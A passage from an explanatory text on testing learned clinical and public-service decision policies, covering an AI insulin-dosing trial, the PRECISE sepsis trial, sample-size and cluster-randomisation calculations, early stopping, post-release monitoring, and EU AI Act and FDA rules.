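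In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 149 patients at three Shanghai hospitals to insulin doses recommended by an AI system or chosen by senior specialists. Over five days, blood sugar was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the system and 73.6% with the specialists, a difference of 2.7 percentage points (95% interval −2.7 to 8.0).

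The trial showed, as it was designed to, that the system was at most 6 points worse. This meets the usual definition of a safe policy, with a margin ζ of 6 points and a δ of 2.5%, but random assignment replaced the assumption that the records contain every important fact. The result is the clearest evidence so far that a treatment policy learned from records can match experienced doctors.

The result is still narrow because the trial excluded patients with severe heart, liver or kidney disease, and doctors had already chosen the type of insulin. The three specialists who chose the comparison group's doses were among the paper's authors. However, a sensor measured the outcome, and the doctors did not use its readings to make treatment decisions. Doctors accepted 752 of 760 recommendations, so the trial tested the policy much more directly than the Swiss trial tested its employment advice.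 An October 2026 review, *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, discusses other randomised trials, but they cover very different technologies, including automatic insulin delivery.

In sepsis, the PRECISE trial has gone furthest in testing a learned rule. It began in June 2024 in six hospitals and randomised 2,012 Group D patients, and doctors dismissed 26.3% of the alerts. Emory University's registry entry, *Precision Resuscitation With Crystalloids in Sepsis (PRECISE)*, lists the trial as completed. Morrison and colleagues describe how it was built and run but don't report whether the alerts saved lives. The algorithm makes a single choice between two common fluids, so even a clear benefit would be weak evidence that policies that set doses every few hours also work.

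### How large a trial has to be

Blood sugar varies little enough that about 63 patients per group were enough in Ying and colleagues' plan, before allowing for dropouts. Death is a yes-or-no outcome, and detecting a small change in it takes far more people. For death rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a fall in mortality from 25% to 23%, this gives 7.84 × 0.3646 / 0.0004, or about 7,150 patients per group. A fall from 25% to 20% would require about 1,100. The AI Clinician team later hoped for a 10% relative reduction, from 16.4% to about 14.8%, which would require about 8,000 patients per group.

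If staff follow only 60% of the advice and the benefit shrinks in proportion, the fall is 1.2 points instead of 2, and the trial needs about 20,000 patients per group. Finding out how staff respond before the trial begins is therefore worthwhile.

#### What to randomise

Services can randomise individual cases, staff, places or periods:

| Randomise | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cases or households | Hearings in Dane County, families in Colorado | Staff may carry lessons from one case to another |
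| Staff | Swiss caseworkers | Colleagues may share advice |
| Wards or offices | Half the offices get the tool | Offices differ, so the trial needs many of them |
| Weeks or months | Each hospital alternates, as in the VASSPR vasopressin trial | Habits may carry over into the next period |
| Starting dates | Every office gets the tool, in random order | Conditions may change during the rollout |

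Randomising groups usually takes more people than randomising individuals, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. The required number grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per ward and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between wards. With 100 patients per ward and a ρ of 0.01, the factor is 1.99, and the trial needs about 14,200 patients per arm instead of 7,150. Having each ward alternate between periods with and without the rule avoids much of this increase, because each ward is compared with itself.

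Random starting dates work well for a service that cannot train all its offices at once, because some offices have to wait anyway and drawing lots is a fair way to choose which ones.

#### When to stop early

An independent committee should check for harm while the trial runs. However, checking five times at the usual 5% threshold raises the chance of a false alarm to about 14%. Trials therefore often require much stronger evidence to stop early for benefit, such as a p-value below 0.001.

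The limit for stopping a trial for harm can reasonably be lower than the limit for benefit. Suppose 1,000 patients in each group have completed follow-up and about 25% have died. Stopping for benefit at p < 0.001 would require about 64 fewer deaths with the policy than without it. A harm limit of two standard errors would stop the trial at about 39 more deaths. The committee will sometimes stop a harmless policy under this limit, but that seems acceptable in order to protect patients from a harmful one.

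### Monitoring a rule that changes its own records

Once staff use a tool, it affects the records the hospital would use to check it. Suppose a hospital sends a specialist to every patient with a predicted risk of death of at least 25%. For one group of patients, the model predicts 30%, and the visits lower their death rate to 20%. A year later, the monitoring team concludes that the model overestimated their risk and retrains it. The new model predicts 20%, so the hospital stops the visits, and the death rate returns to 30%.

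If doctors accept 99% of a treatment policy's recommendations, as they did in the Shanghai trial, later records would contain almost no patients who were treated differently. The hospital would then lack the overlap it needs to tell whether the policy still works. The few patients for whom doctors overrule the policy may be mainly their sickest, so differences in severity would again confound any comparison with the rest.

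Comparing results before and after release does not solve this, because practice also changes for other reasons. In White and colleagues' data, the share of patients given vasopressin rose from 35.2% in 2015 to 45.1% in 2021 without any learned policy. If a tool had been introduced in the middle of that period, evaluators might have credited or blamed it for a change that was already under way.

A better method is to keep a small random group of cases without the tool, and to record for every case what the tool advised, whether staff saw it and what they did. The group must be large enough to detect a difference in outcomes. If a hospital network treats 20,000 patients a year, about 25% die, and a random 10% are treated without the tool, the difference in death rates will have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points after a year. Smaller differences take longer to detect. Staff should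 also report individual errors, which can reveal a fault such as the zeros in the PRECISE software much sooner than death rates can.

### Legal duties and reporting standards

The European Union's AI Act treats many of these tools as high-risk, including systems that help public bodies decide who gets essential benefits, some that help courts, and medical software that needs an outside assessment under medical device law. Developers must manage risks, check their training data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and monitor the system after release. If a system keeps learning, they must also guard against its biased outputs feeding back into it. Organisations that use such a system must assign competent people to oversee it, and public bodies generally must assess its effect on fundamental rights before using it.

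Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most of these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, and from 2 August 2027 for medical devices and other regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A hospital or welfare office should confirm which dates apply to it before making plans.

In the United States, some decision-support software does not count as a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not have to clear it. Among other conditions, the software must advise health professionals and let them check the basis of its advice for themselves. The FDA explained how it interprets the law in guidance issued in September 2022 and revised in January 2026. A program that sets vasopressor doses would probably not easily qualify, because a doctor treating shock has little time to check its reasoning.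 The FDA does not regulate bail or welfare tools.

Neither the AI Act nor the FDA guidance generally requires a randomised trial, so a tool can be legal without anyone having shown that it helps.

Two reporting standards make weak evidence easier to recognise, but a study can meet either one and still evaluate a bad policy. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for studies of prediction models. Because it is meant for prediction, it leaves out some of the information needed to judge a policy's value, such as how many recorded patients were treated as the policy advises. DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, covers the first small studies of decision support in live care, for which researchers should report how people used the system and what errors occurred.

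### Is all this testing too slow?

Delaying a rule that works harms patients. If a policy lowered mortality from 25% to 23%, 20 of every 1,000 patients treated without it would die avoidably. In a trial with 7,150 patients in the comparison group, that would be 143 deaths, and many more patients outside the trial would go without the policy while it ran. Present practice often has little evidence behind it either, so it can seem unfair to demand more of an algorithm than of the people it would advise. Nobody tested judges' intuitions experimentally before letting them set bail, and the guideline on early fluids in sepsis is only a weak recommendation.

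The calculation assumes that the policy works, which the trial is meant to test. A policy that raised mortality by 2 points would cause as many deaths as a 2-point reduction would prevent, and without a comparison group the hospital might never notice. Large estimated gains are also a poor guide, as trials of early vasopressors and vasopressin have shown no clear survival benefit. A single policy can also repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, whereas doctors' mistakes differ.

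The weak evidence for present practice is a good reason to test it, but it does not show that a learned policy is better. A randomised trial tests both at once and gives half of the patients the new policy straight away, so a promising tool reaches patients sooner than it would if hospitals waited for perfect evidence from records. PRECISE shows that a hospital network can build much of a trial's work into its ordinary software.

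The amount of testing should also depend on how much harm a mistake could do. A court that wants to phone more defendants before their hearings could check its data and go straight to a random rollout, because an unnecessary call does little harm. A system that sets drug doses in intensive care needs every test in the sequence. But the AI Clinician's developers reported its results from patient records in 2018, and eight years without a published trial is hard to defend, because either patients have gone without a policy that works or researchers have spent years building on one that doesn't.
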